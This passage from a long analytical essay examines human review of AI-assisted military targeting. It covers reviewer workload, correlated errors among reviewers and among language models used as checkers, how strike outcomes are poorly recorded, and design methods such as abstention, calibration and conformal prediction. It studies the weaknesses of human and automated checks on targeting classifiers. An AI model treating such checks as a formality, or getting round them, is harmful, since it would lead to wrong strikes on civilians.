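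*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), by Lyu, Levari and colleagues, partly reconciles the two results. People who learned after each answer whether they were right missed more of what was rare, while people who got no feedback broadened their idea of what counted. Target reviewers seldom get feedback, so there is some reason to hope they would stay alert. But the people in those experiments had the evidence in front of them. A reviewer often has to look for it in a recent photograph or another database, and after hundreds of correct labels it is easy to cut that search short. The studies of automation bias, in which people made more errors with a consistently accurate aid, also suggest that reviewers would relax.

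### Minutes per target

Looking for contrary evidence also takes time. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, writes that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 342 a day. The paper also cites an official's account that staff processed fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, compared with Maven's present capacity of 5,000. The first day of the war had roughly 1,000 targets, a tempo that Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

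The military has not published how many people reviewed these targets. One possible starting point is a prewar comparison cited by Kahn and colleagues. In that comparison, 20 people using Maven in units such as the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion. The table assumes that each person spends a full 12-hour shift only on review. The last column applies if one commander has to approve every target personally.

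| Targets per day | Staff time per target, 20 reviewers | Staff time per target, 200 reviewers | One commander's time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (average over 38 days) | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2 minutes |
| 1,000 (first day) | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours | 43 seconds |
| 5,000 (reported capacity) | 3 minutes | 29 minutes | 9 seconds |

These figures could be too low, because planners can prepare targets for the first day of a war months ahead, and several commanders may share the approvals. They could also be too high, because the same staff have to choose weapons and estimate harm to bystanders. On an average day, 20 reviewers would just have time to give each site the half-hour check against a recent picture suggested earlier for Minab, but on the first day they wouldn't. With 200 reviewers, there would nearly always be time. The campaign's pace therefore doesn't prove that nobody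 had time to check. But even on an average day, a single commander could hardly do more than read a summary written by someone else.

Official statements are vague about which step got faster. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven and a related data platform with compressing targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). A page later, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". Reviewers could have more time for each target than before if only the collection of intelligence got faster, but they have almost none if the seconds include the review.

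On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a human rights commission of members of the House of Representatives that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to Lenta.ru's Russian summary, the coverage concluded that the question is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

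The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, among them Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment. Their warning is consistent with the arithmetic, but it does not measure how long anyone in Central Command spent on a target. In *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Feldstein had already identified the scale of AI targeting as the new feature of that war.

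Scale and haste multiply each other's effect on wrong approvals. If an armed force screens five times as many candidates with the same classifier, it gets five times as many false flags. If haste also cuts the share of false flags that reviewers catch from 90 to 50 percent, the share they approve rises from 10 to 50 percent, and wrong approvals rise 25-fold. The obvious remedy is to add reviewers.

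### When two reviewers make the same mistake

Like the repeated reviews at Minab, a second reviewer is useful only if the two make their mistakes on different cases. Between full independence and complete overlap, the chance that both miss the same wrong label is

p² + rp(1 − p),

where *p* is each reviewer's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors. At *r* = 0, knowing that one reviewer missed a label says nothing about whether the other did. At *r* = 1, they always miss the same ones. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of wrong labels, independent reviewers jointly miss 1 percent. With *r* = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. Of the 198 false flags in the first example, one reviewer would let through about 20, two independent reviewers 2, and these two correlated reviewers 11.

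Adding reviewers may not lower the joint miss rate much. Suppose that one wrong label in 19 looks right to every reviewer because nothing in the file contradicts it, and that each reviewer independently misses 5 percent of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10 percent overall, and two together miss 5.5 percent, as in the example above. A third reviewer reduces the joint miss rate to about 5.3 percent, and a hundred more would make practically no difference. One person with a different source could catch more of the wrong labels than all of them together.

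Several arrangements described earlier would produce such a correlation. The extra screeners during the Uruzgan operation watched one drone's video, so a shadow that looked like a rifle could fool all of them. At Minab, reviewers could copy a building's function from the same old database entry. A reviewer who sees an earlier label before looking at the evidence may also adopt it, as the second Patriot battery's crew might have done if they had known what the first had reported. Shared training is a less obvious cause. Analysts who have all learned that prayer comes before an attack will misread the same prayer, even if they watch it on separate screens.

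The classifier's errors and its reviewer's errors can be correlated too. If an image is blurred or shows an unusual vehicle, both are more likely to get it wrong. A reviewer who is right on 80 percent of all images may therefore catch far fewer than 80 percent of the classifier's mistakes, because those tend to be on the hard images. Using a second AI model as the checker doesn't necessarily avoid this. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

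No public estimate of *r* exists for any military's target reviews, so 0.5 is only an illustration. An armed force that counts its reviewers without measuring how often they err together has no basis for assuming that *r* is zero.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The best general evidence on teams of people and AI comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own by 0.23. The losses came in tasks where people had to make a decision, as they do in target review.

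The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent, so adding people lowered accuracy. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

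If that pattern holds, the Army analysts who identified objects more accurately than Maven should have gained from working with it. People will then lower overall accuracy as classifiers become more accurate than analysts.

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a strike, however, because it counts a missed target and a bombed family as one error each. The best classifier in the table above raised 90 true flags and 1 false one. If reviewers stopped 70 percent of false flags but also rejected 5 percent of true ones, they would reduce wrong approvals from 1 to 0.3 and lose four or five real targets. The team would make more errors than the classifier alone, but a commander could still reasonably want the review. The meta-analysis is therefore weaker evidence against giving reviewers a veto than against expecting them to improve every decision.

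A later result from medicine is more encouraging. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each set of images, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored the images for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading and about the same rate of false alarms.

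The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone, so it doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, who also found that people did better with AI than alone. It shows that software can direct limited attention to the cases that need a second look. But the designers could check the results against biopsies, and they knew the software had worked on similar images before. Nobody has published a comparable trial of target review.

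## Why mistaken strikes are seldom recorded and learned from

In the Swedish screening trial, a biopsy could settle whether a suspicious image showed cancer. The nearest military equivalent is *battle damage assessment*, in which staff work out what a strike did. Cohen, who reported for CNN on the aftermath of Minab, describes three stages. In the first two, staff answer basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant satellite pictures and other intelligence to establish what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

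The early stages of strike assessment check whether the weapon worked more than whether the target was chosen correctly. If planners mistake a bakery for a weapons factory and the bomb flattens the bakery, assessors at these stages rate the strike a success.

In the American files from Iraq and Syria, nobody had the routine job of checking whether a strike had killed civilians. Hathaway and Khan found that a review often began only after someone alleged that civilians had died.

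1. An officer checks that the allegation is detailed enough, for instance that it gives a specific location and a date to within 48 hours.
2. The officer searches the military's strike logs for a strike at that place and time.
3. If there is one, the officer asks for the video and other records.
4. The officer decides whether it is more likely than not that the strike harmed civilians. If so, the allegation is "credible".

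Most allegations never reached the third step. Officers rejected about a quarter of those that failed for lack of detail, and more than half because they found no record of a strike in the area. But the logs were unreliable, and one officer wrote that they "shouldn't be used to identify strikes". The "explosives factory" that was probably a cotton gin stood 11 km north of Raqqa. The military's coordinates for it are in an empty field more than 100 km away, so an officer who searched the records for the right place might have found no record of the strike.

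The fourth step loses information too. After an April 2015 strike on an electricity substation in East Mosul, an officer thought it "possible" that the coalition had harmed civilians, but rejected the allegation because a witness's account of the third bomb did not match military records. Khan later went there and established that at least 18 civilians had died, and the military changed its finding. "More likely than not" is a reasonable test for a single allegation, but a poor way to count how many allegations are true. If an officer gives each of 100 allegations a 40 percent chance of being true, the officer will reject all 100, though about 40 should be true.

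### Judging a strike from the same video

Reviewers relied almost entirely on aerial video, which the military had recorded to see whether its weapons worked. Clips often lasted only seconds or minutes, too short to show survivors climbing out of a collapsed building. For the Tabqa "weapons factory" whose file mentioned a bakery, the reviewer had two minutes of video obscured by heat and smoke, saw nobody, and rejected the allegation. An officer closed an allegation of 12 deaths in al-Bab, Syria, because there were no chat logs or video of the three nearby strikes. The press release cited "insufficient information" but did not mention that the missing records were the military's own.

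Longer footage can change whether a claim is accepted. One officer had seen a few seconds of video and was about to reject a claim about a strike in West Mosul. After repeated requests, the officer obtained the rest, which showed civilians caught in the blast.

Video is much less useful for identifying people. In November 2016, a crew saw three men and a fire engine near a mortar position just before a bomb landed. The reviewer wrote that even if the men had been harmed, there was too little information to tell whether they were fighters or civilians. A reviewer who has only the crew's video will tend to repeat the crew's mistakes about identity, so the correlation *r* between their errors is probably close to 1.

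A site visit could have broken that correlation. In more than 1,300 files, Hathaway and Khan found one site visit and one other case in which officials interviewed survivors or witnesses directly. A former senior official told Khan that inside the military "you would almost never know" that you had misidentified a target, because the battle moved too fast for anyone to follow up. That is a fair reason for not visiting a town held by ISIS, but a weaker one for not speaking to witnesses when journalists had offered to put officials in touch with them.

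In many cases, the unit that carried out the strike also reviewed it. One special operations unit reviewed a December 2016 strike near Raqqa in a single paragraph, reporting "no evidence of possible civilian casualties" and giving no details of the footage.

### Ninety mistakes stored as successes

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target and that reviews confirm a tenth of those mistakes. The record then shows 10 errors, a rate of 1 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. In general,

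recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors confirmed.

The recorded error rate can therefore rise while targeting improves. If the same force halves its mistakes to 50 per 1,000 strikes, and better reviews confirm 40 percent of them, it will record 20 errors, twice as many as before. A commander who wants a good record has an incentive not to improve reviews.

The other 90 mistakes also distort what analysts learn from experience. An analyst who has worked on 50 such strikes has a 0.5 percent chance of having made no mistake (0.9^50), but a 61 percent chance of never having heard of one (0.99^50). Most such analysts would believe they had a perfect record. The stories that do reach crews, such as the one about hidden rifles that the Uruzgan sensor operator recalled, may mislead them. A crew is less likely to hear about a man who seemed armed but was carrying a shovel.

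A classifier trained on this record would have the same problem. Suppose analysts chose the houses hit in 50 of the 1,000 strikes because men kept opening and closing a gate, and 30 of these were family homes. If reviews confirm only three of the 30 as mistakes, the record counts 47 of the 50 strikes as correct, or 94 percent. The true figure is 20, or 40 percent. The classifier would learn to give houses with busy gates a high score.

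Engineers could easily miss the errors that a classifier learns from false outcomes in the strike record. They normally test a classifier on examples held back from training, but strikes held back from the same record would have the same false outcomes, so a score of 0.94 would look perfectly calibrated. More data would not help either, because a classifier can average out wrong labels that fall at random, but not ones concentrated on whatever fooled the analysts. The record also has no outcomes for houses that nobody struck, and those houses would be the best source of examples of innocent gates.

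It is not publicly known whether any targeting system now in use is trained on strike outcomes. Maven's original detectors didn't need them because they learned from boxes people had drawn on images. The danger is greater for software that ranks people or buildings as likely targets, since its developers need some evidence of who was an enemy, and past strikes are an obvious source.

### The death of Lotfi Hassan Misto

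At 11:42 a.m. on 3 May 2023, an American drone killed a man in north-western Syria. Central Command announced a strike "targeting a senior al Qaeda leader", and officials claimed that the leader was dead. The same day, the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, identified the victim as Lotfi Hassan Misto, who had been grazing sheep (CBS News, *U.S. military concludes airstrike in Syria last May killed a civilian*). Within days, relatives and neighbours told the Associated Press that Misto was a farmer with no involvement in armed groups (Army Times, *US airstrike targeting al Qaida leader in Syria killed a farmer*, 2024).

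The military took a year to reach the same conclusion. US Central Command's public summary, *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024), dates the command's order for a formal investigation to 6 June 2023. Brigadier General John Cogbill finished the investigation on 15 November. Two weeks later, a coalition report still listed the allegation as under assessment, according to Airwars. Central Command did not announce until 2 May 2024 that its forces had misidentified their target and killed a civilian.

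Officials had meanwhile given the Washington Post two versions. Just Security's *Death by Drones* quotes one who was "no longer confident" that the strike had killed a senior al-Qaeda member. Another accepted that the dead man was not the original target but still believed that he belonged to al-Qaeda. The evidence for that belief is classified, but a rival group controlled the area, and al-Qaeda, which usually announces its members' deaths, did not announce one. If the second official's view had prevailed, the military could have recorded the strike as a hit on a less important enemy. In Misto's case, rescuers and reporters contradicted the first announcement. More than three years after the Barisha strike, the Pentagon still had not accepted that the men in the van were civilians.

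Cogbill's investigation was much more thorough than most reviews from Iraq and Syria. His ten-person team had no direct part in the strike and received training in cognitive bias and red teaming. They interviewed more than 40 witnesses, sought information from aid and human rights groups, and visited sites in the United States, Iraq and Jordan. The summary lists no visit to Syria.

But outsiders have learned very little from the investigation, and the cause of the mistake remains secret. According to the summary, the strike complied with the law of war and with policy, and there were "several issues that could be improved", but these are not listed. CBS News reported that the investigation recommended no action against anyone. Neighbours told Airwars that aircraft had been over the area for nearly two weeks, so if the crews were watching Misto, they had far longer to observe him than the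 team in Kabul had with its target.

### The missing review of Minab

Staff completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week of the Minab strike, and their work indicated that the United States was responsible. But Cohen's three sources said that nobody had ordered the third stage as of early July 2026. They said that this review almost always follows a noteworthy strike and called its absence unprecedented.

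A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. The official said the two could not run at the same time because the case needed someone independent of every agency involved in the strike. This argument has some merit, since the DIA oversees the database that contained the wrong label and would have been examining its own work. But one source said both could have gone ahead, with the investigators using the DIA's review as evidence. The official's argument is also weaker because the general's findings went back to Central Command, which had run the campaign.

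The sources suspected a political motive. In 2025, a third-stage review had undermined President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency later lost his job. These events give commanders a reason to avoid another such review, but don't prove that they acted for that reason.

Central Command also let only a few officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. Secrecy can encourage witnesses to be frank, but other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the information to avoid the same mistake.

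Central Command's own staff seem to have learned some lessons. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, a news item from September 2026, reports that the command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. An AI check would have found the school only if it compared the entry with information outside the target database.

### The 2022 action plan

In August 2022, before Minab, the Pentagon promised to collect and use such lessons in its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025. One objective, on misidentification and cognitive bias, called for red teams to question target identifications before a strike and for standard terms for describing certainty.

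The plan also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise commands, teams to assess allegations, and a common database of incidents. The old files had no standard place to record the cause of a mistake, so an officer counting misidentifications would have had to read each file.

In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported that the military had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. In February 2025, seven were mostly complete and four partly complete (an appendix counts six and five). Slow hiring caused some of the delay, and the steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. The database was supposedly on track for first use in October 2025, but the same report describes it as unusable in tests. It may therefore have had problems before the Army stopped funding it.

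The work on standard terms of certainty shows how an action can be formally complete and still change little. In Uruzgan, the pilot's use of "possible" had hidden how sure the screeners were. The Joint Staff has since added standard terms to its manuals. The inspector general objects that the manuals are only advisory and that commanders still have no defined level of certainty for positive identification. The Joint Staff answered that the plan required only standard terms in doctrine. The plan's wording supports this, but the officer who approves a strike still has to decide what "reasonable certainty" means.

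There was also no agreed way to tell whether the plan worked. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended setting goals and measures for the plan's effect, but the Pentagon rejected the recommendation. There is no good evidence that the plan reduced misidentification. Misto's death, eight months after the plan was published, is not much evidence against it, because most of its actions were not yet due.

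In February 2025, under the new Trump administration, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed abolishing or sharply reducing the centre. Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work stopped anyway. The Army halted its funding for red team instructors, though it had reopened its red team school only in 2023. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, by a staff member of CIVIC, which campaigns for the programme, reports that the workforce has shrunk to 10 percent of its original size and that seven of nearly 40 people remain at the centre. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* counts nine, probably because it includes two military members.

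Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, partly agreed with the inspector general but saw no need for a plan to comply with the law. He argued that the Pentagon already complied, because it had appointed the senior official Congress required and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also assigns specific work to the official and the centre, and listed the recommendation as unresolved. Just Security writes that the Pentagon is violating the law, but the inspector general found only that it "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which the law requires. The Joint Staff said it already shared lessons with commands and could not share them faster without risking their quality. Colby expected a review of the civilian harm policy to finish by the end of 2026.

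Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from about ten people to one, who then had to cover the Iran war. In May, the command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, knew of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used, according to The Intercept. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. When a senator asked about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools, Cooper said that the command had not looked into them. Five days later, he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend looking into the reports, and that only Minab corresponded to an American strike. More than half of the allegations that officers rejected from Iraq and Syria had also failed because they could not be matched to a known strike, sometimes as a result of errors in the log.

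## Designing a classifier that shows when it may be wrong

Armed forces seldom learn after a strike that a label was wrong, so people need to see that a label is doubtful before anyone acts on it. A classifier that always returns one best guess makes this difficult. Designers can instead let it withhold a label, correct its confidence scores, have it return several possible labels, or attach evidence that a reviewer can check. Most public tests of these methods use medical data or ordinary photographs, and a few use satellite and radar images.

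### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a building is a military target with probability *p*. A strike on it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, while holding fire misses a real target with probability *p*. Striking has the lower expected cost only if

(1 − p) × C(wrong strike) < p × C(missed target),

which rearranges to

p > C(wrong strike) / (C(wrong strike) + C(missed target)).

If a commander considers a wrong strike 99 times as bad as a missed target, *p* must exceed 99/(99 + 1), or 99 percent. At a ratio of 9 to 1, it must exceed 90 percent. The ratio is a moral and legal judgement that can't be derived from data, but the formula makes it explicit. A commander who would strike at 90 percent is treating bombing a family by mistake as no worse than missing nine targets.

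The classifier can also abstain and leave the case to an analyst. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for this. In the cost terms of *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the classifier should abstain whenever its best label has a higher expected cost than abstaining. Suppose a wrong strike costs 99, a missed target 1 and an analyst's review 0.1, and *p* is the probability that the target is military. The classifier should then answer "military" only if (1 − *p*) × 99 is below 0.1, which means *p* above 99.9 percent, and "not military" only if *p* is below 10 percent. It should send all other cases to the analyst. A lower review cost would widen the range of probabilities that require review.

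Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for abstaining, regardless of how good the person who takes over the case is. In *learning to defer*, the software also uses past decisions to estimate how likely the person is to be right about the particular case. It hands the case over if the person is at least as likely to be right as the software. The standard version counts all errors equally, so an armed force would have to add back a separate penalty for a wrong strike.

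People's accuracy also varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose success at clearing healthy mammograms fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. If a classifier would be right about such a case 78 percent of the time, it should defer to the radiologist in the early morning but not in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a classifier that tracks the person's recent results and hands over fewer cases when those results get worse. It outperformed ordinary deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the tests used simulated experts. The method depends on someone finding out whether the person was right, which rarely happens in targeting.

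Deferral can also send reviewers an unrepresentative mix of cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where about 3 percent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the software deferred a tenth of all cases, it deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the collapsed lungs. That is reasonable, since a classifier should be less sure of what it has rarely seen. But when 226 volunteers each classified 150 deferred galaxy photographs, those whose queue was mostly one kind of galaxy made more mistakes on that kind than those with a balanced queue. The researchers suspect that people come to doubt a long run of identical answers. If so, reviewers whose queue is almost entirely civilian may start labelling some civilian cases military.

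The largest practical test of abstention is in German breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the PRAIM study, in which the software marked images as normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high, and otherwise gave no prediction. *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease* gives the results for 463,094 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6 percent more than those without it, and recalled fewer women for further tests. The women were not randomly assigned, and the study can't separate the benefit of abstaining from the benefit of the predictions. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes a related design that sends uncertain images to the radiologist without the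 software's label, so the label can't influence the reading.

### When 99 percent is not 99 percent

All these thresholds assume that *p* is a true probability. Engineers test whether a classifier's confidence can be used as *p* by running the classifier on labelled images it has not trained on, grouping its answers by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of each group.

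A low average calibration error can hide overconfidence in the labels that lead to strikes. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 labels, 400 have a stated confidence of 80 percent, and 320 of those are right, so that group is perfectly calibrated. The other 600 have a stated confidence just over 99 percent, but only 570, or 95 percent, are right. The expected calibration error is about 2.4 percentage points, which looks acceptable. But if a mistaken strike is treated as 99 times as bad as mistakenly holding fire, striking on any of the 600 has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, compared with 0.95 for holding fire. The threshold rule would still approve all 600 strikes because it relies on the stated confidence.

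*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which uses remote-sensing images, also argues that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between mistakes and abstentions once the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each label, which helps if the classifier is overconfident about "military" but not about "civilian" and someone has measured the difference.

Engineers can also correct the scores themselves. The simplest common method, *temperature scaling*, divides the classifier's raw number *z* by a constant chosen to make the scores fit a set of held-out images. A *z* of 4.6 gives a confidence of 99 percent. If the constant is 2, *z* becomes 2.3 and the confidence falls to 91 percent. Fitting one constant takes little data, but dividing by it doesn't change the ranking in a two-label classifier, so wrong labels at the top of the list stay there. The constant is right only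 for conditions like those in the held-out images, so a new sensor angle, like the one in the Air Force test, would require a new constant.

Even in familiar conditions, 99 percent accuracy is hard to prove. A classifier with a true error rate of 1 percent would still get 300 labels in a row right about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300). So testers need roughly 300 checked labels with no mistakes before they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 for the 99.9 percent threshold above. They would need the same number again for each new kind of terrain.

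Another safeguard is to detect images unlike the training set and make the classifier abstain on them. Engineers call this *out-of-distribution detection* and usually report two measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image is scored as less like the training set than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing would give 50 percent. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its cut-off is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

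*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) compares several established methods on ordinary photographs. The crudest uses the classifier's own confidence to judge whether a picture is familiar. Its AUROC averaged 89 percent, but it accepted 43 percent of the unfamiliar pictures as familiar. A method based on distance from the training images in the network's internal representation had an AUROC of 94 percent and accepted 27 percent. That average includes 1 percent for one collection of nature photographs and 46 percent for a collection of places, so a good result on one kind of unfamiliar picture does not guarantee a good result on another.

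*GEPC* (2026) uses radar images, which are closer to military surveillance, and treats patches of empty sea as familiar and patches containing a ship as unfamiliar. This tests whether software can detect ships. Detecting that a ship's type was missing from the training images would be more useful for identification, and is probably harder.

None of this would have exposed the mistake in Kabul, where "car" was the right label for the Corolla.

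### Several labels instead of one

*Conformal prediction* turns a classifier's single answer into a set of possible labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The procedure is short enough to do by hand.

1. Take some images with known labels that the classifier has not trained on, say 19.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label.
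3. Sort the scores. To be right 90 percent of the time, take the 18th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with *n* images and an accepted miss rate α, it is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the cut-off is 0.80.
4. For a new image, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 0.20.

If the classifier gives a new image 55 percent for "truck", 30 percent for "school bus", 12 percent for "missile launcher" and 3 percent for "tank", the set contains "truck" and "school bus". If a clearer picture gets 93 percent for "missile launcher", the set contains only that label.

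*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. When the new image's score is ranked with the 19 old scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. Eighteen of those places are at or below the cut-off, so the set contains the right label at least 90 percent of the time. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are not calibrated, but the new image must be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that it could just as well have been any of them. If the 19 old images show vehicles in a desert, the guarantee does not apply to an image of a vehicle in a jungle.

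The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 98 percent of military sites and 82 percent of civilian ones, and half the test images showed each kind. The average is 90 percent, as guaranteed. In a city where one site in a hundred is military, the average drops to about 82 percent, and nearly all the failures are civilian sites whose set contains only "military".

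Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found failures like these in practice. On skin images, the sets contained the right label more often than guaranteed for common moles and less often for melanoma. On tissue images, the guarantee held for the clinics that had supplied the training data but failed for two others until the researchers recalibrated with 1,000 of the new images. They also warn against treating a one-label set as especially trustworthy, because the guarantee applies to all sets together. If there are only two possible labels, a set containing both rules out neither. *Careful Judge* (2026) treats such a set as an abstention and sends the case to a person.

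*Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) presents a method designed to handle differences between regions. Its test on satellite images of 62 kinds of land use around the world is the closest to a test on a target database. The method aimed to produce sets of labels that contained the right one 90 percent of the time. It achieved 88.6 percent overall, with more difficulty in Asia and Europe, and the typical set contained seven labels. The usefulness of such a set depends on the reader. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes, an expert who always recognises the right label if it is in the set and a person who picks from the set at random. With these satellite sets, the expert would be right nearly 89 percent of the time and the person picking at random about one time in eight.

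Designers can also make some omissions count for more than others. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, added a penalty for harmful actions, such as sending a melanoma patient to a routine appointment. On chest X-rays for COVID-19, this cut severe errors from 4.68 to 0.54 percent. A targeting version could penalise leaving out "school" more than leaving out "warehouse". Their method also does not certify a claim when there are too few examples. With a limit of 5 percent on severe errors, it did not certify a claim about one rare skin cancer. With a limit of 1 percent, it certified nothing on any of the paper's medical datasets.

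### Do the sets help people decide?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave 450 people one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of name in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the software's three most likely labels, and some saw conformal sets, which were as likely to contain the right answer but had fewer labels when the software had high confidence. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed labels on all three tasks, scoring 59 percent against 55 percent for emotions. But the software alone was more accurate than people with conformal sets on two of the tasks. For objects the software recognised badly, such as batteries and blankets, the sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

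Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, studied distribution shift by adding blur, frost or snow to photographs. Their 600 participants chose from 1,000 labels. The table shows the participants' estimated accuracy on distorted photographs that were hard for the classifier.

| Typical size of the conformal set | No AI | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
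|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| About 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

In both rows, a single label from a classifier that was performing poorly was worse than no help. The conformal set helped a good deal in the first row and not at all in the second. On distorted pictures that were easy for the classifier, people did best of the three displays with one label (90 percent) and worst with the set (80 percent). The shifts tested were also fairly benign, because the sets grew large enough to still include the right label most of the time. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) found that methods designed to keep sets small lost coverage when the pictures changed, more for some classes than others.

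Prediction sets can be calibrated separately for each group so that none gets worse coverage. In the human experiments of *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), this widened the differences in how much people benefited, and for some groups it made decisions worse than with no sets. When a set contains both "barracks" and "school", the reviewer still has to find out which is correct.

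### Explanations and evidence

Explaining a classifier's choices may lead people to accept more of its correct labels without helping them catch the wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People rejected 40.0 percent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If 90 of 100 labels were right, reviewers who behaved the same way would accept about four more of the right labels with explanations, but would still catch only about four of the ten wrong ones.

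Other experiments also found that people often accept wrong advice from AI. In a tutoring task reported in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as bare labels, with reasoning or with highlighted text. Shown only a wrong label, experienced tutors gave a wrong answer 66 percent of the time and other participants 76 percent. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people switched to the AI's answer 48 percent of the time when it was right and 34 percent when it was wrong. Confidence scores did not reliably prevent such errors in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), where five medical experts looked at blood cells and agreed with the software in 12 of 30 responses to wrong predictions. However, for half of the wrong predictions, the score itself wrongly indicated low uncertainty.

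None of these experiments used military images, but a plausible reason for the pattern would apply to them too. An explanation usually gives reasons to accept the label, and a reader without another source can judge only whether it sounds right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the underlying evidence tended to rely less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to rely on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to check the evidence. *Counter-explanations*, which give reasons why the software may be wrong, look more promising. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which counter-explanations reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations.

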